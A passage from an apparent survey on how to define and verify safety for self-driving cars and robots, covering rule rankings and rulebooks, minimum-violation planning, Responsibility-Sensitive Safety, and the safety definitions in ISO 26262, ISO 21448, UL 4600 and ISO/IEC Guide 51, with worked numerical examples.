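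Constraint and performance are also harder to separate when a system has no safe stopped state. Park and colleagues' guarantee for a single robot depends on stopping it and keeping it stopped. That doesn't work for an aeroplane, and a robotaxi that stops in traffic may block an ambulance. In the hallway test by Kim, Menon and colleagues, the moving obstacle filled the whole corridor and travelled at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed, so the robot was safe only in a side pocket or at its goal.

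Suppose the pocket is 10 metres ahead of the robot and the obstacle is 15 metres behind it. Ignoring acceleration time, the robot needs 6.7 seconds to reach the pocket, and the obstacle will get there in 8.3. If the robot waits more than about 1.6 seconds, it can no longer escape.

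## Ranking the rules and breaking the least important

Official rules can conflict in the same way as in the delivery van example. As Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point out, Singapore's driving handbooks tell drivers to leave a gap of 1 metre when passing a parked vehicle and never to cross a solid double white line. Researchers in formal verification deal with such conflicts by ranking the rules by importance. A car that can't obey them all should break the least important ones, and as little as possible.

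### Minimum-violation planning

*Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) turns the idea of breaking the least important rules into an algorithm. A designer writes the robot's rules as temporal-logic formulas φ1, …, φn, with the most important first, and attaches a reward to each. A run earns the reward for every formula it satisfies, and the planner looks for a run with the highest total.

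If meeting formula φi earns a reward of 2^(n−i), the total reproduces a strict ranking, because each rule earns more than all the rules below it combined. With four rules, the rewards are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the top rule earns more than the other three together, which total 7.

The obvious method is to try every subset of the rules and check whether some run meets it, but that takes up to 2^n searches, or 1,024 for ten rules. Tůmová and colleagues need only one search:

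1. Translate each formula into a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the runs meeting the formula.
2. Combine these automata into a single one that accepts runs meeting any subset of the rules and carries the rewards as weights.
3. Pair the combined automaton with a model of the robot's possible states and moves, so that every path through the result is something the robot can do.
4. Search the result for a path leading to a loop with the highest possible reward. The robot follows the path once and then repeats the loop forever.

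This search provably always finds a best run. But the combined structure can grow exponentially with the length of the formulas, and the model has to fix the result of every move, so the movements of oncoming traffic must be known in advance. Each formula is also treated as either met or broken, so a wheel 5 centimetres over the line is penalised as heavily as a whole car on the wrong side of the road.

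### Rulebooks

Censi and colleagues replaced yes-or-no formulas with scores. Their framework has three definitions:

- A *rule* is a function r that gives every run x a number r(x) ≥ 0, which measures how badly the run breaks the rule. A score of zero means full compliance.
- A *rulebook* is a finite set of rules with a priority order. The order may give two rules equal rank, and it may leave some pairs unranked.
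- A run x is *at least as good as* a run y if, for every rule that x breaks more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less.

The scores matter most when the car has to break a rule. Suppose the speed limit is 45 km/h and the score is 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise. If the car has to exceed the limit, driving at 50 km/h and driving at 80 km/h get the same score. If the score is instead the time spent above the limit multiplied by the excess speed, driving at 80 km/h scores worse. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies as the score, so that a car that can't avoid a collision will still brake.

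A designer can leave some pairs of rules unranked and decide their order later. Censi and colleagues proved that ranking an unranked pair, merging two rules of equal rank into one score, or adding a new rule at the bottom of a rulebook never reverses a strict preference between runs. A national rulebook could therefore leave room for cities and manufacturers to add detail. Inserting a new rule higher up may reverse earlier preferences.

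### Scoring the delivery van

Suppose the delivery van is in a lane 3.9 metres wide instead of 4.5. The van then leaves only 1.8 metres, and the 2-metre car can't pass without crossing the line. The rulebook has four rules: don't collide, keep 1 metre of clearance, stay in the lane and reach the destination. There is a long gap in the oncoming traffic, so none of the three options below leads to a collision.

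| Option | Collision | Clearance missing (m) | Distance over the line (m) | Destination missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait forever | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pass with full clearance | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Squeeze by | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The best option depends on the ranking:

| Ranking, highest first | Best option |
|---|---|
| Collision, clearance, lane, destination | Wait forever |
| Collision, clearance, destination, lane | Pass with full clearance |
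| Collision, destination, lane, clearance | Squeeze by |

If reaching the destination is the lowest-ranked rule, the car never moves, because waiting breaks only that rule. Ranking it above lane-keeping is enough to make the car pass. If the designer ranks it above both lane-keeping and clearance but doesn't rank those two against each other, either way of passing is better than waiting, and the rulebook doesn't determine which one the car should take.

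Squeezing by is the best option only because the scores measure how much each rule is broken. Under the yes-or-no scoring of Tůmová and colleagues, squeezing by breaks both the clearance rule and the lane rule, while passing with full clearance breaks only the lane rule and so would be better under every ranking.

### Why not use weights?

A designer could instead give each rule a weight and add up the weighted violations. Suppose the weights are 3 per metre of missing clearance, 2 for missing the destination and 1.8 per metre over the line, in the same order as the ranking that makes the car pass. The total is 2 for waiting, 1.8 × 1.2 = 2.16 for passing with full clearance and 2.88 for squeezing by, so the car waits.

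Lowering the weight on lane-keeping to 1 reduces the penalty for passing to 1.2, so the car passes. But if the next van is 1 metre further from the kerb, the car has to cross the line by 2.2 metres, which carries a higher penalty than waiting. The strict ranking makes the car pass both vans. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) lists this dependence on the scenario among the reasons that weights are hard to tune. It adds that, in general, no set of weights reproduces a strict ranking when the scores can take any value.

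Their planner avoids the problem by rounding each violation to one of a limited number of levels and combining the levels into a single number, with the highest-ranked rule in the leading digits. For example, the steps could be 10 centimetres, with 16 levels per rule and the rules ranked in the order collision, clearance, destination, lane. Passing with full clearance then scores 12, waiting scores 16, and squeezing by scores 6 × 256 + 6 = 1,542. An ordinary solver can minimise that number, and the result follows the ranking to within the rounding.

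Strict rankings have a weakness that weights don't, because they accept any loss on a lower rule for the smallest gain on a higher one. If lane-keeping ranked above clearance and every path were available, the car would pass as close to the van as it could without touching it, just to cross the line by a few centimetres less.

### Satisfying a rule too well

Planners often score a run by the *robustness* of a temporal-logic formula, a number that is positive when the run meets the formula and negative when the run breaks it. For the condition "clearance is at least 1 metre", the robustness at any instant is the clearance in metres minus 1. "Always" takes the lowest value over the run, "eventually" takes the highest, and "and" takes the lower value of its two parts. Squeezing past the van at 0.4 metres therefore has a robustness of −0.6 for the clearance rule, and passing at 1.3 metres has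 +0.3.

This measure does not depend on how long a violation lasts, so a car that stays 40 centimetres from the van for one second scores the same as one that stays there for a minute. Halder and colleagues propose a measure that combines the size of a violation with its timing.

Positive scores cause a different problem. Suppose the planner maximises the robustness of the clearance rule before it considers the destination. Passing the van at exactly 1 metre scores 0, but waiting 5 metres behind it scores +4, and waiting 20 metres behind it scores +19. The car therefore stays behind the van, even though the same ranking made it pass before. If it had to pass, it would move as far into the oncoming lane as it could. In both cases, it breaks a lower rule to exceed the requirement of a higher rule that it had already met.

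Rulebooks avoid this problem when the outcome is certain, because a run that meets a rule scores zero however wide the margin. The problem returns when the scores are probabilities. Suppose the chance of a collision is 1 in a billion if the car waits and 1 in 100 million if it passes. If avoiding collisions is the top-ranked rule, the car waits forever to avoid the extra risk.

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, gives each rule a risk measure, such as the expected violation or the average over the worst cases, and a threshold γ. If q is the risk of a driving policy under a rule, only the excess counts:

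e = max(q − γ, 0)

The planner takes the rules in order. For each one, it keeps all the remaining policies that are within that rule's threshold or, if none are, those that exceed it least. With a collision threshold of 1 in 10 million, waiting and passing are equally acceptable, so the planner applies the lower rules and the car passes. Wongpiromsarn tried the method on a simulated highway merge with rules on collisions, braking by the car behind, headway and comfort.

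A threshold also removes any reason to choose the safer of two acceptable policies, even when the safer one satisfies the other rules equally well. The designer could fix this by adding a second collision rule, with no threshold, at the bottom of the rulebook.

### Relaxing the specification in advance

With a ranking, the car decides which rule to break as it drives. Designers can also calculate how much the specification needs to be weakened and weaken it before the machine goes into service. Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance*, did this for a simulated household robot that looks after a person with memory loss.

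The robot and the person move around a floor of 7 × 7 squares. The person moves at random, and the robot has to reach and serve them without colliding or running out of battery. Ideally, it would move slowly and serve the person quickly. Morse and colleagues considered six speed limits, from v ≤ 1 to v ≤ 6, and ten time limits, from t ≤ 1 to t ≤ 10 cycles. Pairing each speed limit with each time limit gives 60 specifications. One specification is weaker than another if it allows everything the other allows and more. The strictest is v ≤ 1 with t ≤ 1, and the weakest is v ≤ 6 with t ≤ 10.

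The probabilistic model checker PRISM calculated the robot's chance of meeting each specification, assuming the robot always chose its best action but started from its worst position. A designer sets a minimum probability and looks for the strictest specifications that reach it.

The strictest specification was impossible to meet. With more than 5 units of battery charge at the start, Morse and colleagues found three workable compromises:

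- v ≤ 4 with t ≤ 4
- v ≤ 3 with t ≤ 5
- v ≤ 2 with t ≤ 6

None of these is weaker than another, so the calculation can't determine which is best. Morse and colleagues preferred the slowest for safety. That is sensible if speed endangers the person, but a person who has fallen may need the robot within four cycles. The probabilities also depend on the model of how the person moves, and Morse and colleagues acknowledge that realistic figures for that model may be hard to get.

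### What happened when controllers followed a ranking

Censi and colleagues ran their planner for a Renault Zoe test car with two rulebooks for passing a stationary vehicle. When the rulebook ranked clearance above lane-keeping, the planned path crossed the lane boundary. When it ranked them the other way, the car stayed in its lane and passed too close to the vehicle.

*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) presents a controller that handles more realistic vehicle motion. The controller first tries to satisfy every rule, using control barrier functions as constraints. If that is impossible, it relaxes the lowest-ranked group of rules and tries again, then works upwards through the combinations of groups until it finds a feasible run. It keeps violations of the relaxed rules small by including them in the objective it minimizes.

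They tested it in three simulated scenes with parked cars, pedestrians and a moving vehicle in the next lane. The rulebook had eight rules, with clearance from pedestrians at the top and a minimum speed at the bottom. In each scene, the car couldn't satisfy all eight. In the first two, it got past the parked cars by driving below the minimum speed and broke no other rule.

In the third scene, a pedestrian had just got out of a parked car. The controller relaxed the minimum speed rule, and its car stopped behind the parked one and stayed there. This was correct under the ranking, since stopping broke only the lowest-ranked rule, but Xiao and colleagues called it undesirable. They relaxed the lane rule by hand to get the car past, and noted that a "reach goal" rule ranked above lane-keeping would have ruled out the stop.

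They also compared a controller that knew the whole scene in advance with one that could sense only 20 metres around the car. The table shows how badly each broke the minimum-speed rule, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Scene | Whole scene known | 20-metre sensing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

These scores overstate how well the 20-metre controller performed. It stopped behind the parked car in the original version of the first scene, so Xiao and colleagues moved the parked cars slightly in the first two scenes and relaxed the lane rule again in the third. It also needed about 0.9 seconds of computation per step on a desktop computer, during which a car at 12 m/s travels nearly 11 metres. The tests show that a controller can follow a ranking faithfully, but that doing so will leave it stuck if the rulebook lacks a rule it needs.

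### Perfect compliance with a richer specification?

A defender of perfect compliance may argue that the ranked rules are merely parts of one richer specification. Xiao and colleagues define a run as satisfying the ranking if the car had no better run available. A car that always takes a least-violating run therefore complies perfectly with this condition, which we can call φ*.

But whether a run satisfies φ* depends on how it compares with the alternatives, as with "take the shortest route". So φ* is not a specification in the sense that perfect compliance requires.

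This standard is also very demanding. Xiao and colleagues use it to pass or fail recorded drives, and a drive fails if their software can find an alternative that is even slightly better. They expect this to fail too many drives and suggest adding a "provisional pass". By the same standard, the controller with 20-metre sensing failed in all three scenes, because a car with more information could have done better.

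A car can meet φ* and still be unsafe. No situation counts as impossible under a rulebook, so when every option is catastrophic, the car takes the least catastrophic one. Suppose a car speeds round a blind bend, finds stationary traffic and chooses the gentlest available crash. The car has done the best it could if its options are compared from the moment the traffic comes into view, but it fails if they are compared from before the bend, because slowing down would have been better.

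To define safety with a ranked rulebook, someone has to decide which rules the car must obey to count as safe. The definition still requires perfect compliance, but with fewer rules, so the objection is partly right. Unlike a plain list, though, the ranking lets designers state beforehand when the car may break a lower-ranked rule and still count as safe, as when it crosses the lane marking to pass the van.

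They could instead write exceptions into each rule, but Halder and colleagues think listing every combination of rules that might conflict is often intractable. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs, before counting larger combinations, and a single ranking determines which rule takes priority in each pair.

Ranking therefore answers the argument that no car can obey conflicting rules, but not the argument that the list may be incomplete, as the car stuck behind the parked car illustrates.

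### Who sets the ranking

In 2019, the rulebooks in nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering driving in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen ranked groups, including rules for rare situations, such as not scaring farm animals. They hold that human safety always ranks first but that the other priorities are open to debate. They think national or global regulations should set the priorities that concern safety and liability after a public discussion, rather than leaving the choice to engineers.

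Others take the ranking from data. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for driverless cars, treats its ranking as a baseline because different driving situations call for different priorities. Its algorithm swaps the ranks of whole groups of rules until the ranking matches people's judgements of sample drives as closely as possible. The resulting ranking reflects the judges' preferences, but the judges may not be the people the car endangers.

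The rules themselves can also depend on data. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 rules, some of which measure how closely the car follows a recorded expert drive. One allows a deviation of up to 2.4 metres. A car could break that rule by leaving more room for a cyclist than the expert did, even though this would be safer.

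In one of Censi and colleagues' tests, changing how collisions were ranked changed which vehicle the car hit. They simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, both approaching at 1 m/s. One was driving the wrong way in the car's own lane, and the other was driving correctly in the opposite lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it had to hit one of them. When all collisions were ranked equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to brake. When avoiding collisions that would be its own fault ranked above avoiding others, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. The second ranking spares a driver who has done nothing wrong, but it also shields the car's manufacturer from blame for a crash that would have been less severe under a different ranking.

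## Safety as not causing accidents

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that absolute safety is impossible in traffic. They call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway may have other cars in front of it, behind it and on both sides. If one of them swerves towards it, the car may have nowhere to go, so no action open to it is absolutely safe. Designers would have to keep the car parked to prevent it from ever being boxed in, because this can happen on any motorway with more than two lanes.

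All three worked at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They replaced absolute safety with *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), under which a car is safe if it never causes an accident and is careful enough to allow for reasonable mistakes by others. The idea comes from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm somebody. Courts usually decide what was reasonable after an accident, but RSS defines it beforehand in formulas, so engineers can prove a car complies instead of inferring its safety from accident-free miles.

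RSS starts from five rules:

1. Don't hit anyone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give you, not something you take.
4. Be careful where you can't see well.
5. If you can avoid an accident without causing another, do so.

Under the third rule, a green light does not entitle a car to hit a vehicle stuck in the junction. The fifth rule can override traffic law. *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (Shashua, 2017) gives crossing a solid line to escape a collision and going round a double-parked vehicle to avoid danger as examples of permitted illegal moves. Whether the car behind the delivery van is safe therefore depends on how it treats the oncoming traffic, not on whether it crosses the line.

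### The safe distance

Suppose one car follows another in a single lane, at speeds v_r (rear) and v_f (front). The front car may suddenly brake, but at no more than B. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, and in the worst case it is still accelerating at a during that time. It then brakes at b or more until it stops. The smallest distance at which it can't hit the front car is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

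or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance. The last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

For illustration, let both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s². Then

d_min = 15 + 0.375 + 124.03 − 56.25 ≈ 83 metres,

which the rear car covers in about 2.8 seconds.

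When the distance is smaller than *d_min*, the situation is *dangerous*, and the rear car must make a *proper response*. During the response time, it may accelerate at no more than *a*. After that, it must brake at *b* or more until the distance is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the distance is safe. The front car must not brake harder than *B*.

On a road with several lanes, a situation is dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The distance that became unsafe last determines who must respond. If a car moves into the lane 20 metres ahead of a follower, with both travelling at 30 m/s, they are already too close lengthwise. The danger begins when the sideways distance also becomes unsafe, and the proper response is to stop moving sideways. The follower is driving straight and has no sideways movement to correct, so the car cutting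 in is responsible for any crash. If that car instead moves in 90 metres ahead and the gap later shrinks below the safe distance of 83 metres, the follower must brake.

Cars that face each other need enough room for both to stop. Suppose the car passing the van drives at 5 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s², while an oncoming car at 50 km/h brakes at 3 m/s². (RSS requires less braking from the car in the correct lane.) With the same response time and acceleration as before, the safe distance is 55 metres. The oncoming car also covers 83 metres during the 6-second manoeuvre, so the road must be clear for about 138 metres beyond the point where the passing car rejoins its lane. The 90 metres calculated earlier were enough to avoid a collision, but not for both cars to stop if the pass went wrong.

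### Why a properly responding car never hits the one ahead

The proof works by induction, showing that each stretch of driving that begins safely also ends safely:

1. A car that has not yet set off has hit nobody from behind, and it may set off only when the distance is safe.
2. From a safe moment, the distance may stay safe for ever. Then there is no collision, because cars must become dangerously close before they touch.
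3. Otherwise the distance at some moment falls to d_min. By definition, that is enough for the car to react and brake without touching the front car. It either regains a safe distance or stops.
4. If it regains a safe distance, the argument returns to step 2. If it stops, it waits until the distance is safe, and the argument again returns to step 2.

In control theory, the states in which the car is at a safe distance and the states it passes through while responding properly together form a safe set.

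It follows that if everyone responds properly, nobody collides. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this result "utopia" and extend it to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users.

The duties also don't conflict. A car surrounded by five others calculates the highest acceleration it may use with respect to each of them and keeps to the lowest. RSS doesn't require a front car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind. If it did, the surrounded car might have to brake and accelerate at once. A car can therefore fulfill all its duties whatever the drivers around it do, as long as its own brakes work as assumed. No car could do so if one of the duties were "never be in a collision".

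### Sound assumptions and usable driving

The distance of 83 metres depends heavily on the chosen numbers. The table shows the distance as each one changes separately, with both cars still at 30 m/s.

| Assumption changed | Safe distance (m) |
|---|---|
| None | 83 |
| Front car may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 94 |
| Response takes 1 second | 111 |
| Front car may stop instantly | 139 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 42 |

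If a car assumes that the one ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s², but the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s², the car behind may hit it at 9.5 m/s. Assuming that the car ahead can stop instantly removes this risk, but on a busy motorway other cars would constantly move into the 139-metre gap this requires. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the assumed values, because these determine what drivers may expect of each other. A German regulation already lets an automated car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², according to the engineers' association IEEE (2022).

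A manufacturer can raise the braking figure b by fitting better brakes, and raising it from 4 to 6 halves the distance. The manufacturer can only estimate B, because it describes the braking of other people's cars.

### Roads that don't match the formula

Estimating b is also difficult. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined RSS with funding from Intel, which employed Weast and owned Mobileye at the time. A car brakes less well downhill, in a bend, with worn tyres or with wet or overheated brakes. Knowing a road's average friction isn't enough either, because the front car may brake on a strip cleared of snow while the follower's tyres, slightly to one side, are on ice. In the motorway example, a car that is expected to brake at 4 m/s² but can manage only 3 needs another 41 metres and, in the worst case, hits the stopped car at nearly 16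 m/s.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), like a safety filter, becomes impractical if it always assumes the road is icy. Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe following distance for two cars travelling at 25 m/s, with the front car braking at no more than 1 g (9.8 m/s²). The distance is about 40 metres if the rear car can brake at 0.6 g, but 695 metres if it can manage only 0.05 g on ice.

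Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the formula, which compares only where the two cars stop. A follower with better brakes can hit the front car while both are still moving, even if its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, but now the follower brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s². The original formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the follower gains about 2.4 metres on the front car before its better brakes take effect, so it needs at least that much distance. They added a term for such cases.

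To handle variable roads, Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small ones, such as "flat, dry motorway" and "hill with possible ice". Engineers prove a safe distance for each, using the worst values within it, and the car switches between them as conditions change. Near a bridge in freezing weather, it would assume ice before detecting any. The proof then holds if the car has selected the right domain, but that selection is uncertain. Koopman and colleagues admit that this might look like just moving the uncertainty elsewhere. The method lets the car keep short distances on good roads, but someone still has to show how often the car mistakes ice for wet asphalt.

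### What a logician adds

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, restated the theory so that its assumptions are easier to see. An RSS rule becomes a pair (C, P). C is a condition that the car can check now, such as "the distance is greater than d_min", and P is a proper response. Each pair has to meet two requirements:

- *Safety:* if C holds and the car carries out P from that moment, it has no collision.
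- *Responsibility:* while carrying out P, the car obeys the five rules.

The safety proof for one car assumes that the other cars behave responsibly. The responsibility requirement on that car justifies the same assumption in the proofs for the others.

This version states explicitly that b must be smaller than B. The 2017 proof also used that assumption, but only in passing, and the collisions that Koopman and colleagues found occur when it is false. Hasuo also shows that the second requirement has no rigorous proof even in the simplest case, because "recklessly" and "be careful" have no exact definition. The mathematics can prove that a car with a safe distance won't hit the one ahead, but not that the car is blameless, the property RSS is named for.

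Coverage is another problem, because each of the huge number of driving situations needs its own pair and its own proof. Hasuo's practical answer is to use RSS as a run-time safeguard around an ordinary planner. In situations that no pair covers, the planner operates on a best-effort basis, without a guarantee.

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) extends this design to cases where an assumption fails. In its example, a car has to pull over and stop at a chosen place on the roadside. As long as the other vehicles hold a constant speed, a first rule guarantees that the car gets there without hitting anyone. If one of them speeds up or slows down, the car falls back on the original RSS rule, which guarantees only that it avoids a collision. The paper proves both guarantees, but the fallback still depends on a weaker assumption,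 that other vehicles brake no harder than a set limit.

### Blame and harm

Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian crossing where its light is green, and a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead. If the car responds after half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², it hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss a case of this kind and conclude that the car is not responsible, because it had priority and the pedestrian entered the road when the car was too close to stop. They add that a car in this position can drive at normal speed without worrying about the pedestrian.

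At 30 km/h, the same car would have stopped in 10 metres. Two fleets could therefore comply with RSS equally well while one injures many more people at crossings.

The 2017 definitions also have gaps once a crash is unavoidable. The fifth rule requires an evasive manoeuvre only if it prevents the collision, so a car with priority has no formal duty to brake when braking would only soften the impact. Any sensible designer would make it brake anyway, but for a reason outside RSS. The limit on how hard the front car may brake can also cause harm. Suppose a child runs out 8 metres ahead of a car travelling at 12 m/s. Braking at 10 m/s², the car stops in 7.2 metres. If it brakes at only 8 m/s², the limit that the driver behind is entitled to assume, it hits the child at 4 m/s.

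RSS also forbids a car to avoid one crash by causing a milder one. When Censi and colleagues simulated a car that had to hit one of two approaching vehicles, RSS would have kept it in its lane, where the impact was harder. Shashua defends the prohibition by arguing that a car can't reliably predict how severe a crash will be, since there may be a baby in the back seat of the vehicle it hits instead. This is a good reason for caution when the two crashes look similar, but a poor one when the choice is between a cyclist and a traffic cone, although knocking over a cone may not count as an accident.

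In some crashes, none of the vehicles that collide is responsible. Suppose a car follows another at the safe distance of 83 metres. The car in front has not kept its own safe distance from a stationary lorry, and swerves at the last moment to avoid it. The follower may need up to 139 metres to stop. If it can't swerve and hits the lorry, RSS does not hold it responsible, because it was entitled to assume that the car in front was keeping a safe distance.

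Shashua denies that RSS exists to protect manufacturers from liability, and points out that it never lets a car cause a collision merely because the car has the right of way. Shashua argues that refuting RSS would take an accident in which it assigns blame contrary to common sense. Mobileye found no such accident among 37 types of crash that cover 99.4 per cent of the 6 million crashes in a US government study. This is evidence that RSS assigns blame much as people do, but it doesn't answer the objection about the two fleets, because people could agree with how RSS assigns blame in every crash and still prefer the slower cars.

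A better reply is that regulators can change what cars may assume about other people. If cars could no longer assume that pedestrians will wait at a red light, a car that failed to slow down would be to blame. But no moving car can allow for a person who steps out directly in front of it. Mobileye makes a similar point about streets lined with parked vehicles, where the safest car would drive so slowly that it blocked traffic. Somebody has to decide how much danger to accept so that traffic can move, and the five rules don't specify how much.

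### RSS in standards and on the road

IEEE published a standard on this subject, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. For a set of common situations, it lists the minimum assumptions that developers must consider about what other road users might do, but it does not prescribe the RSS formula. For a vehicle following another car, for example, developers must assume a maximum for how hard the car ahead will brake. At a junction with a blocked view, they must make assumptions about the speed and acceleration of any road user who may be hidden. The assumed behaviour must be "reasonably foreseeable", which IEEE defines as technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. According to the IEEE working group's web page, the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system. A companion document, IEEE 3321, covers how to choose the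 values.

The working group is still active, and IEEE (2026) reports a May 2026 amendment that adds situations and types of road user. The group's eight voting members include Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Aurora, but not Mobileye. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a complement to the standard that covers what other road users may reasonably expect of the automated car.

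RSS isn't always the main standard for assigning responsibility for simulated crashes. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) replays each conflict with a reference driver in place of the car under test. The main reference driver, a model based on a United Nations regulation, brakes gradually, as people do. RSS, which draws a sharp boundary between safe and unsafe, is one of two additional checks.

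Mobileye still relies on RSS, which its *Responsibility Sensitive Safety Unwritten Rules of the Road* describes as the basis of the driving policy in its automated vehicles. Techtime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla* reports that more than 100 self-driving Volkswagen vans with the Mobileye Drive system are in pilot programmes in the United States and Europe. In June 2026 Mobileye announced plans for its own robotaxi business.

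Mobileye does not treat RSS as a complete definition of safety, because the proof covers only the car's decisions. A car that follows RSS can still crash if its cameras fail to detect the vehicle ahead. Mobileye therefore sets one target for the driving policy, which should never cause an accident, and another for the perception system, which should go as long as possible, on average, between errors that lead to a crash. It has since decided that a target based on an average is not enough, and has added a requirement to eliminate unreasonable risk.

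## Safety as acceptable risk

The main standards for road vehicles define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, the requirement that Mobileye added to its targets. By this definition, a car that could kill somebody is still safe if the probability is low enough for society to accept. Applying the definition requires deciding how much risk is acceptable and estimating how much a given car poses, and the estimate is hard to make when the harm is rare.

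### How the standards define it

Two hypothetical cars show how safety, as the standards define it, differs from perfect compliance with specifications. Car A must park within 20 centimetres of the kerb but sometimes stops at 25, which endangers nobody. Car B meets every specification, but its designers assumed that people would cross only at marked crossings, and it hits someone who crosses elsewhere.

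ISO 26262 covers faults in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. Koopman and Widen set out the chain of definitions in its 2018 edition:

- *Safety* is the absence of unreasonable risk.
- *Unreasonable risk* is risk that people judge unacceptable in its context, "according to valid societal moral concepts".
- *Risk* is the probability of harm combined with its severity.
- *Harm* is physical injury to people.
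- A *hazard* is a potential source of harm that comes from malfunctioning behaviour.
- *Malfunctioning behaviour* is a failure, or behaviour that departs from the design intent.

Car A can still be safe because its malfunction endangers no one. Car B injures somebody without malfunctioning, so it has no hazard under ISO 26262. Koopman and Widen observe that the standard rests on the implicit assumption that a system is safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. Meeting the specifications is therefore enough for safety under ISO 26262, as it is under perfect compliance, but it is not necessary.

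Engineers using this standard grade each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. For example, steering that pulls sharply to one side at motorway speed could kill, and cars are often on motorways. This hazard gets grade D, which demands the most rigorous development, if many drivers couldn't correct the fault, and grade B if nearly every driver could. The third part of the grading is hard to apply to a driverless car, because there is no driver to correct a fault.

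In practice, manufacturers check that no individual hazard poses an unreasonable risk and then consider the vehicle safe. But small risks add up. Suppose the limit for each hazard is one death in 100 million hours of driving. A car with 300 hazards, each at 90 per cent of that limit, would kill somebody about once every 370,000 hours.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with cars that are dangerous even when nothing has failed. It keeps the definition of safety from ISO 26262 but adds hazards that come from an insufficient specification, such as the missing rule in car B, or from insufficient performance, such as a camera that can't detect a cyclist against a low sun. Developers search for unknown hazardous situations and keep reducing them until the remaining risk is reasonable. The standard allows for gaps in specifications but relies on developers being able to close enough of them before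 they sell the car.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, calls a system safe if its remaining risk is acceptable as defined by its *safety case*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. UL 4600 counts damage to property and the environment as well as injury, and strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards. However, the manufacturer writes the safety case, so it has considerable freedom to choose what "safe" means, and could call a car safe for meeting a limit that allows a lot of risk.

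ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises committees that write standards for all kinds of products, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. This definition applies whether the harm comes from a fault, a bad specification or a product working exactly as intended.

| Definition | Car A: breaks a specification harmlessly | Car B: meets every specification and does harm |
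|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Safe, if the same fault is harmless in other situations too | Outside the definition, because nothing malfunctioned |
| ISO 21448 | Safe, since the breach leads to no harm | Unsafe, if such collisions are likely enough to be unreasonable |
| UL 4600 | Safe, unless the safety case relies on the parking rule | Unsafe, if the total risk exceeds the limit in the safety case |
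| Guide 51 | Safe, since the risk is tolerable | Unsafe, if society doesn't tolerate the risk |

A single collision doesn't make car B unsafe under any of these definitions. It is evidence about the risk, and one collision in a billion trips would be weaker evidence than one in a thousand.

### Doing less harm than people do

The words "unreasonable" and "tolerable" do not give engineers a numerical target, but human driving can provide one. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry proposed that authorities should license automated driving systems only if the systems are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. The commission called this a *positive risk balance*. It wanted automated cars to avoid accidents as far as technology allows, but did not think the remaining risk should keep them off the road if the balance was positive.

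The commission also set other limits. For example, a car that can't avoid a crash must not choose its victims by personal characteristics such as age or sex. Koopman and Widen note that the car industry usually focuses on the risk balance and leaves out these limits.

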